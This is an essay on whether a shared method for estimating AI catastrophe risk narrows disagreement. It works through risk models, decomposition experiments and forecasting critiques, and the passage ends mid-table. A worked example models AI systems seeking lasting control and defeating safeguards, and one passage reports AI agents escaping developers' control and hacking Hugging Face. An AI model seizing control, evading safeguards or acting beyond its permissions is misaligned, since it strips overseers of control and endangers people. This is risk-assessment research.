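# Does a shared method for estimating AI catastrophe risk narrow disagreement, or move it into the inputs?

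## What a common risk method fixes, and how far estimates differ now

An estimate of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that a defined disaster happens within a defined period. Some estimates are single numbers that people give in surveys, and others are calculated from models with dozens of parts. The models build on methods from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke the catastrophic failure of a power station into smaller events, gave each a probability and calculated the total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of these techniques on a complex engineered system.

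A common method is an agreed procedure for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. It specifies the event, the time horizon, the structure of the model, and how assessors obtain and combine their numbers. Governments that want to limit the risk would need one, but people who study the risk disagree about whether it would bring their estimates closer together.

### The parts of an estimate

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. Someone has to define the disaster before either can start.

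The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different sizes. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, applies it to events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as summarised by Jackson and colleagues. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve it for harm that reaches about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allows recovery. They call a loss from which humanity could never recover "existential". A person could, without contradiction, think the Californian event likely within a decade and the existential one a remote possibility.

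Estimates can also differ just because they cover different periods. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century, so two people who quote 1% and 9.5% may agree on the annual risk.

A risk model's structure is the chain of steps from the present to the catastrophe, including how the steps are linked but not the numbers assigned to them. Analysts choose this structure early and find it hard to revise. Any route to disaster that it omits adds nothing to the total risk. Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 22 experts, suspect that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk because of such omissions.

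Each step then needs a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. With that proviso the probabilities along the chain multiply:

P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Ignoring that condition can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose that two steps each have a 10% chance, and that both depend on the same underlying fact, so that they happen together or not at all. The chance of both is 10%, but an analyst who multiplies the standalone figures gets 1%. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that steps are independent. They consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

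The last element is the aggregation rule, which reduces several people's estimates, or a distribution, to one figure. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 1.4%. The choice of rule alone changes the result about sevenfold.

Parties can agree on most of what a risk estimate requires, including the event, the horizon, the structure and the aggregation rule. They can also agree on a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts (elicitation), which sets whom to ask, in what form, and whether the experts see one another's answers. That leaves the inputs, the numbers that the method needs but does not supply, such as the probability of one step.

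Some inputs are based on data. An engineer can estimate a valve's failure rate from a reference class, a set of past events that yields a frequency, and researchers have begun to tie some inputs for AI-assisted cyberattacks to test results. No comparable record exists for an AI system seizing control from people, so assessors have to use their judgement. That judgement depends partly on their prior, the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence under discussion.

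People who reason correctly can still disagree because they start with different priors. Suppose one person gives a claim a 50% probability and another gives it 1%, and both then learn of a finding that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, takes the first person to 91% and the second to 9%. Their estimates differed by a factor of 50 before the finding and still differ by a factor of about ten after it. Forecasting studies have tested how far real people move when they share evidence.

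### The present range

The spread of a set of estimates is usually measured as the highest estimate divided by the lowest, so a spread of 100 is two orders of magnitude.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the distribution of the 1,321 answers. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range from 0% to 100%. Because the lowest answer is zero, the ratio of highest to lowest has no finite value. A minority of high answers pulls the mean to about three times the median, so an official summary could honestly give either figure, depending on the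 aggregation rule.

Respondents gave these answers without a common method. The question sets no time horizon and does not break the risk into a chain of steps. One respondent may have had the next thirty years in mind and another the whole future of the species. Some unknown part of the range therefore comes from different readings of the question, which a shared definition could easily fix, but this is unlikely to account for most of the distance between 0% and 70%.

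A narrow range of estimates would not settle much by itself either. Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a factor of about 4.5. Kauk does not treat these as independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Estimators who share sources will tend to agree whether or not the sources are right, so a narrower range counts in a method's favour only if the agreement comes from something better than copying.

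### Why governments want comparable numbers

A tolerable level is the probability of catastrophe that the parties to an agreement agree not to exceed. Touzet and colleagues sketch how one might work inside a single country: developers model the risk of their systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a threshold fixed in advance. An agreement between countries also requires assessors on both sides to give the same AI system roughly the same risk estimate. Otherwise, the limit restrains only the party whose assessors give high estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI developers also have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate the risk.

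The European Union already expects companies to do some of the modelling. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, commits signatories to using "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling and to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". Each company defines and justifies its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.

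Jackson and colleagues write that the Code does not define the state of the art and that there is no consensus on what it is. They compare two leading proposals. In one, analysts pick a set of scenarios and estimate each link in turn. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Specialists have not agreed on which representation suits which AI risk, and results are hard to compare when two groups model the same scenario differently. Many workshop participants expected the field to need several models, built on different assumptions, and did not want to settle on one. Currently, two companies could both comply with the Code and give the regulator results that nobody can place on one scale.

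Governments agree on the aim, but no method for achieving it had been published by early December 2026. The body closest to the technical work is a ten-member network of government institutes that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) announced in July that the network had completed its first guidance document, which covers how to evaluate AI systems. Evaluations mostly measure what a system can do, and Touzet and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its outputs.

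In September 2026, a group of national leaders signed a statement calling for governments to coordinate common standards, and for UN member states to explore an institution that could convene them when AI capabilities cross set thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters, and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries absent (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The next day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged a UN Security Council meeting to support common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

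The closest thing to an intergovernmental method is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI and Anthropic joined this time, but the United States and China did not. The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. The declaration does not define a catastrophe or specify a time horizon, a model structure or a tolerable level of risk.

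### Two assessors, one model

Suppose negotiators have filled those gaps by agreeing on the event (a permanent loss of human control to AI systems), the date by which it must happen to count, and five steps that lead to it. Two assessors, A and B, now fill in the probabilities. The steps and numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step, given the earlier ones | A | B | Ratio A/B | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gap |
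|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build AI systems capable of taking control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 2. Organisations give such systems wide freedom to act | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 13% |
| 3. Some of the systems try to take lasting control | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.78 | 33% |
| 4. The attempt defeats safeguards and human resistance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.85 | 36% |
| 5. The loss of control is permanent | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 15% |
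| Product | 20.4% | 0.096% | 213 | 2.33 | 100% |

(Logarithms are to base 10, and the shares do not sum exactly because of rounding.)

A arrives at about 20% and B at about 0.1%. They differ by no more than a factor of seven on any single step, and typically by a little under three, yet their results differ by a factor of about 213. Multiplying the steps produces a large gap whenever the differences mostly point the same way. A threefold difference on each of five steps would give a 243-fold difference in the result (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

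The fifth column shows where the gap comes from. The total ratio is the product of the step ratios, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(A's total / B's total) = log(ratio at step 1) + … + log(ratio at step 5)

Dividing each step's logarithm by the sum of the logarithms gives that step's share of the disagreement. Steps 3 and 4 account for about 70% of it. If B accepted A's figures for those two steps, B's estimate would rise to 4% and the spread would drop from 213 to about 5. Complete agreement on step 1 would only reduce the spread to 189.

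The rule has limits. If B had given the higher number on some step, that step's logarithm would be negative and would offset part of the gap. Zero has no logarithm, so the rule can't be applied to the survey respondents who answered zero. Adding logarithms works only for a single chain of steps, so dividing up the difference is more complicated in a model that sums several routes to the same event.

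If the tolerable level of risk is 0.1%, B's estimate is just below the limit and A's is about 200 times the limit, even though both followed the same procedure correctly.

According to the narrowing view, a common method brings estimates like these closer together because it makes A and B state their assumptions. They can then look for evidence on steps 3 and 4 instead of arguing over 20% versus 0.1%.

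The relocation view is that a common method moves the disagreement into the inputs and leaves the estimates about as far apart. A and B already share every part of the procedure. They disagree because they have different priors about how advanced AI systems and the people guarding against them will behave, and agreeing on a procedure can't supply those priors.

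## The case that a common method narrows the range

The best arguments that a shared method narrows disagreement come from people who build AI risk models, though none of them promises that assessors will reach the same number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed procedure in which assessors whose estimates diverge compare their reasoning "to reduce extreme variance". Jackson and colleagues expect a good model to identify the main drivers of expert disagreement, and they think building one clarifies people's assumptions before anyone enters a number. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers partly because people can check them against incident records, forecasts and experiments, and correct them.

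### How probabilistic risk assessment for AI works

Nobody can break an AI system into components with known failure rates, as nuclear engineers can with a reactor, so Wisakanto and colleagues start from a taxonomy of the system's "aspects". The four top categories are capabilities, domain knowledge (such as expertise in biology), affordances (the tools, access and surroundings the system has) and impact domains (the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm). Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards.

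Assessors work through the taxonomy one entry at a time. They suppose one aspect reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and consider what harm becomes possible. They look for harm a system could cause through its abilities, such as planning an attack, and through its mistakes. With a fixed list, two teams are less likely to assess different dangers just because each started with its favourites.

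Next, the assessors trace pathways in both directions. Working forward, they might go from advanced reasoning to exploiting a software flaw, then to the failure of critical infrastructure and the resulting harm. Working backward, they might start with a harm such as mass manipulation, then identify the detailed understanding of human psychology it would require, and then the strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour that such understanding needs.

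Assessors give every pathway a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for economic, environmental and other damage. Eight of the nine likelihood levels span a factor of ten each, from the top band (a chance of at least 1 in 10) down to 1 in 100 million, and the ninth is for events that are practically impossible. Assessors estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones and combine these into a likelihood for the whole pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because they think an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise.

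However, the bands make agreement harder to measure, because two estimates in the same band can differ almost tenfold, and two in neighbouring bands almost a hundredfold. Assessor A's 20% falls in the top band, and assessor B's 0.096% falls three bands lower.

For each pathway, assessors also log the steps, their assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. Team members first estimate the risk independently. If their estimates diverge widely, they compare assumptions and revise, a process adapted from the Delphi technique, in which experts reconsider their answers after seeing those of others. The team then adopts the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating the risk. If A and B were a team and neither gave way, they would report a single figure, A's 20%, but B's government would have little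 reason to accept it.

The method is available as a spreadsheet, which was in initial user testing when the paper appeared. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test how consistent different assessors are, and they concede that the resulting risk levels "may not be perfectly reproducible".

### Five ways to narrow a range

A procedure like this could bring estimates together in five ways, and they differ a good deal in how much they can achieve.

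The simplest way a common method narrows the range is by having everyone answer the same question. Assessors fix the time frame at the start, for example at one or five years, and the severity scale defines "globally catastrophic" as at least 500 million deaths or comparable damage. This removes differences that come only from reading the question differently, but it doesn't narrow the gap between A and B, who had already agreed on the event and the deadline.

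Assessors also have to make their own numbers consistent. Someone who puts the overall risk at 20%, but whose answers for the separate steps multiply to 2%, has to change something. So does anyone who thinks a whole chain of events is more likely than its least likely step. Checking for consistency can change a careless estimate a lot, but not always towards other people's, since someone with a low estimate may find that their own steps imply an even lower one. It also can't show whether A or B is right, because both sets of numbers multiply correctly.

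A third benefit of a shared method is that it helps people find where they disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend stating priors openly when a model is a Bayesian network, since this gives assessors "a structured focal point" for discussing their different beliefs. A and B differ mainly over whether AI systems would try to take lasting control and whether safeguards would stop them, so researchers know which experiments would be worth running. But finding the disagreement doesn't change anyone's estimates, and it works only if everyone accepts the same steps. Someone who expects disaster to come by a different route can't express that view in any of the steps.

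Shared evidence can do more to narrow the range. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which take an expert's judgement as the prior and update it with test results. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) that gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. Assessors would consider how closely the test resembles the pathway, then record the 30% as partial evidence about the step where someone circumvents the safeguards.

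A small calculation shows how this could work for A and B, who put the chance that an attempt defeats safeguards and human resistance at 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose they agree that a series of trials measures this chance, and that each holds the initial estimate as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier trials. A standard Bayesian model then gives:

updated estimate = (10 × initial estimate + successful attempts) / (10 + number of trials)

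If three of ten trials succeed, A's estimate moves to 0.50 and B's to 0.20. If 30 of 100 succeed, A's moves to 0.34 and B's to 0.28. The ratio between the estimates falls from 7 to 2.5 in the first case and to 1.2 in the second. With enough trials, the starting points hardly matter.

All of this holds only if they agree that the trials resemble the real event. If A believes that a highly capable system would behave differently under test, A will give the results little weight. Many of the disputed claims are also single propositions, true or false, rather than rates that can be measured by repetition, and evidence about them need not reduce the spread. In the earlier example of Bayes's rule, two people started at 50% and 1%. If they had instead learned of a finding ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, they would have dropped to about 9% and 0.1%, and the ratio between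 their estimates would have grown from 50 to about 90.

Finally, anyone with access to the log can recompute the result, replace an input and see what changes. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants wanted AI developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. Participants also supported tracking the assumptions behind each input and the evidence for them, so that assessors would know which assumptions to revisit when new findings appeared. This scrutiny should catch arithmetic mistakes, outdated figures and numbers that an assessor chose to please an employer.

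Secrecy limits how far a common method can narrow the range. Workshop participants favoured publishing general findings but sharing detailed scenarios and inputs only with trusted technical bodies, because the details could help attackers. Rival governments might therefore be unable to check the inputs they disagree about. Even with full access, a critic can show that an input has weak support without having a better one to offer.

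### What settling one step achieves

Suppose that trials eventually persuade both A and B that the chance of defeating safeguards and human resistance, their fourth step, is 0.3. Their results become:

A: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 8.7%

B: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.29%

The spread falls from 213 to 30 whatever value A and B agree on, because a shared number cancels when one result is divided by the other. Their results would now be in neighbouring bands on the scale that Wisakanto and colleagues use.

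Whether A and B reach the same decision depends on the agreed value. With a tolerable level of 0.1%, only A originally found the system over the limit. At the agreed value of 0.3, both find it over the limit, as they would at any value above about 0.104, although their estimates still differ thirtyfold. If the trials had pointed to 0.05 instead, A would have arrived at 1.5% and B at 0.048%, and they would still disagree about whether to allow the system. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two risk models can give very different figures for expected damage and still rank safety measures in the same order, and the ranking may matter more to a decision-maker than the figures.

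This is probably the best argument for the narrowing view. Evidence can accumulate one step at a time, and each settled step divides the spread by the ratio at that step, so a common method can narrow the dispute without resolving all of it. But the argument works only if evidence can settle some of the steps and people disagree substantially about those steps. Time will settle whether developers build AI systems capable of taking control, but A and B hardly disagree about that. Just over half of their remaining gap, measured in logarithms, comes from whether such systems would try to take lasting control, and it is much less clear what experiment would settle that.

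### Experiments on breaking a question into parts

The narrowing view also relies on an older idea that people judge the parts of a question better than the whole. Researchers call this judgmental decomposition and have tested it mostly on quantities they could look up.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five such questions. Some students estimated the answer directly, while others estimated its parts and the researchers did the arithmetic. When asked how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, 64% of those who estimated directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who worked through smoking rates, daily consumption and exports. Across three groups of students and 13 comparisons, the typical answer built from parts was less accurate than the typical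 direct answer only once. Estimating the parts helped most on the questions students knew least about, and made almost no difference for the number of American families, which they could already guess well.

Decomposition still left large errors on hard questions. One question was about a contest in which Philadelphia high schools sent in as many handwritten postcards as they could. In one group, the typical direct guess was wrong by a factor of 831, and the typical answer built from parts was wrong by a factor of 148. The students making the estimates could reasonably guess the city's population, but they probably had little idea how many cards each participant wrote.

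A larger experiment had more mixed results. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten questions. Decomposition improved accuracy on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions. The paper reports a typical improvement of roughly 20-fold on these six, but this figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them, which is the more natural way to compare ratios, gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Decomposition made people less accurate on three of the four questions with small answers. For annual Argentine immigration to the United States, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of about 5, and estimates built from parts by a factor of about 47.

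They also reported how much people's answers differed, which is more directly relevant to whether a shared method narrows disagreement. The table shows the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of the answers, calculated from their figures. Extreme guesses don't affect this measure of spread.

| Quantity | Spread of direct estimates | Spread when built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.9 | 1.6 |
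| Number of US presidents | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 10 | 138 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 42 | 55 |
| Area of the US | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 23 | 71 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 100 | 12 |
| Car accidents per year | 15 | 52 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 100 | 29 |
| World wheat production per year | 2,000 | 7.8 |

The spread narrowed on five questions, in two cases dramatically, and widened on the other five. A wider spread was not always worse. On the car accident question, the correct answer was 24.1 million a year, but three quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million. The middle half of the answers built from parts ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, which includes the correct answer.

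Studies of probabilities, which are closer to the AI case, are somewhat encouraging. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students assessed 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through a series of conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. The second method was more accurate, and students' answers changed less when they repeated the questionnaire. That consistency doesn't show that different students agreed more with each other. Evidence on real forecasts is thin. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review posted on an online forum, reports that only a few studies have compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole directly. In one of those studies, people extended a series of past data more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation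 separately.

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition works when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The immigration question did not meet the last two conditions, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors were not independent.

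The risk of an AI catastrophe is certainly hard to estimate as a whole. Each step may or may not be easier to estimate, and people who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next. A gave a higher number than B at all five steps, so multiplication has compounded the error of whichever one is further from the truth.

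## The case that the disagreement moves into the inputs

Assessors A and B could follow the procedure of Wisakanto and colleagues exactly, log every assumption, and still have no data to look up for the step where AI systems try to take lasting control. On the relocation view, people estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe are usually in this position.

### What can justify a probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability only by pointing to past frequencies, a theory they both trust, or the forecaster's own judgement.

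Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents, and picking a different set of drivers might change the answer by about 20%. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that someone estimating the chance of Greece leaving the euro could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it. Two governments could agree to start from past frequencies and still get very different numbers, because each would choose its own reference class (the set of past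 cases it counts).

Forecasters can estimate a risk from theory instead of past frequencies when the system is simple enough, as with asteroid impacts. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a human-level system needs about as much computing power as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these calculations far shakier than those used for asteroids, and the calculations don't cover loss of control.

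That leaves judgement, where forecasters still draw on past cases or a theory but don't have to show them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events. But they object to governments acting on those probabilities, because they believe a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The essay's argument applies to each step of a shared method, though the essay is not about shared methods. Splitting a catastrophe into steps helps if some steps have a record or theory of their own. Surveys of companies could inform A and B's second step, on how much freedom organisations give AI systems, but probably not their third, on attempts to take control. As evidence settles the easier steps, the remaining disagreement is increasingly about the steps that people can estimate only by judgement.

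### Why the guesses land so far apart

Missing data matters more because people's guesses are so far apart. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold difference. Guesses about ordinary quantities vary less because some answers are plainly impossible, such as a population of 20 billion for Tanzania, but a guess at a small probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

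Even good data may not do much to narrow disagreement about extreme events. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular curve relating the number of deaths to how often attacks that deadly occur. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. If the curve bends down slightly where there are no data, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000 or more. Two analysts could use the same records and formula and still get estimates that far apart because they disagree about the bend.

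Multiplying the estimates spreads the results further. titotal notes that the product of several numbers with independent errors tends to follow a lognormal distribution, which can cover many orders of magnitude. Suppose many assessors estimate the same five steps, and their answers at each step typically vary by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If their errors at different steps are unrelated, the results typically vary by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. The middle 90% of results then spans a factor of about 3,200, or slightly less because no probability can exceed 1. The range is wider still if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next.

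The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

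This result partly supports the narrowing view, because a shared elicitation procedure would fix the wording and remove a huge artificial difference. But negotiators would first have to choose the wording, and each side could predict which version would favour it. If assessors then agreed, it might be only because they had all seen the same examples.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a good record can support an estimate that the forecaster can't explain. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For a one-in-a-million event, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

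They find that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), F would need about a trillion.

The numbers are so large because F and G follow different rules only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and G loses little even there. If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage on those events is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score. Averaged over all events, it is:

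ε × ε/4 = 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025 per forecast

Luck affects scores far more than F's advantage does. The variance from luck is about 0.1 for a single forecast and 0.1/N for the average of N forecasts. The standard deviation of that average falls to 0.000025, the size of F's advantage, only when N reaches 0.1/0.000025², or about 160 million.

This result depends heavily on F and G predicting different events, so their luck doesn't cancel out. If they predicted the same events, they would score identically on 99% of them, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

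Their conclusion about AI still holds after the correction. A lower floor takes more forecasts to detect. If a forecaster never goes below 0.01%, detecting that takes forecasts on about 100,000 rare events. Skill at predicting other rare events also may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this just because the forecaster has been right about elections. So A and B can't settle their dispute by deferring to whichever of them has the better record.

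### Whether unreliable means too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster infinitely for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but only very slightly for overstating a rare risk, so an unsure forecaster does best to overestimate. They also think people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction.

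One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who use high estimates to argue for restricting freedom. That is a rule about who must justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the risk is small. Two governments might well disagree about the rule, since one that fears AI could demand that developers prove their systems safe.

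The essay also relies on judgements about probability. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own 15% estimate techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this was about a thousand times higher than an estimate they would call techno-optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015%. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, a judgement that compares the probability with and without restrictions.

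Kapoor and Narayanan have since kept their position on forecasts but changed their minds about some of the facts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they repeated that AI risk estimates lack a foundation and added that the effects of policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argued that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated ones. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said their framework would hold unless there was a sharp break, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves.

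AI agents then escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents attracted attention when they were far from causing serious harm. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on such questions, including self-improvement.

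The September essay gives the narrowing view some support, because real events changed the views of two committed sceptics on a question close to A and B's fourth step, whether safeguards would hold. But they summarise the change without figures, so a reader can't tell whether they now think a catastrophe is slightly more likely or ten times more likely.

Defenders of forecasting argue that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is making a forecast, and that different people will read the word differently. Probabilities also show what would change someone's mind. A person who thinks a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid is 80% likely has mostly allowed for it already, so if it happens, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe can rise by at most a quarter. Someone who gave the attack a 1% chance could raise theirs up to a hundredfold.

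Advocates of a shared method also point to cases where forecasts gave useful warning. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. That rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. New evidence kept arriving, and events settled the question within three months. Forecasters can't count on either with an AI catastrophe. The example is a good defence of stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that a shared method would make people's estimates converge. The advocates readily accept that estimates of AI risk vary widely because people see the world differently.

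### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of these differences in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models extracted the arguments behind guests' opinions on AI risk, and a third combined the results. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values.

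On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments from different speakers and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. For each contradiction, they identified the premises that clashed. They then separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement. The table compares the root disagreements with the pattern expected if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

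| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Two of the guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether an ecosystem of good AI systems could make catastrophic failures recoverable. They also disagree about whether people's history of finding countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a risk that may allow no second chance.

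Assessors use causal claims and forecasts to judge how likely one step is, given the steps before it. These make up about two thirds of the root disagreements, as the relocation view predicts. Only 19% are about current facts, so about four fifths would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. But Koçak and colleagues point out that research can test causal claims and forecasts can be checked against what happens, whereas conflicts over values need negotiation. On their account, the disagreement is over the inputs, but evidence might still resolve much of it.

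The study counts disagreements but doesn't measure how much each contributes to the gap between estimates, so one causal dispute could matter more than ten factual ones. Podcast guests are also not a representative group of risk assessors. Human reviewers did check the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196.

### Agreement through a shared omission

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories about existential risk and found 70 mechanisms across the two sides. A negotiated model with five steps can't include them all. People who adopt it may stop thinking about the dangers it leaves out, and the shared structure would then hide a disagreement instead of moving it into the inputs.

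A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In experiments with these diagrams, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". One tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

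People who noticed the gaps should have counted the missing failures under "all other problems". The last column shows what that category should have received, based on the answers of comparable people who saw the full tree. The results come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Group | Missing branches | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
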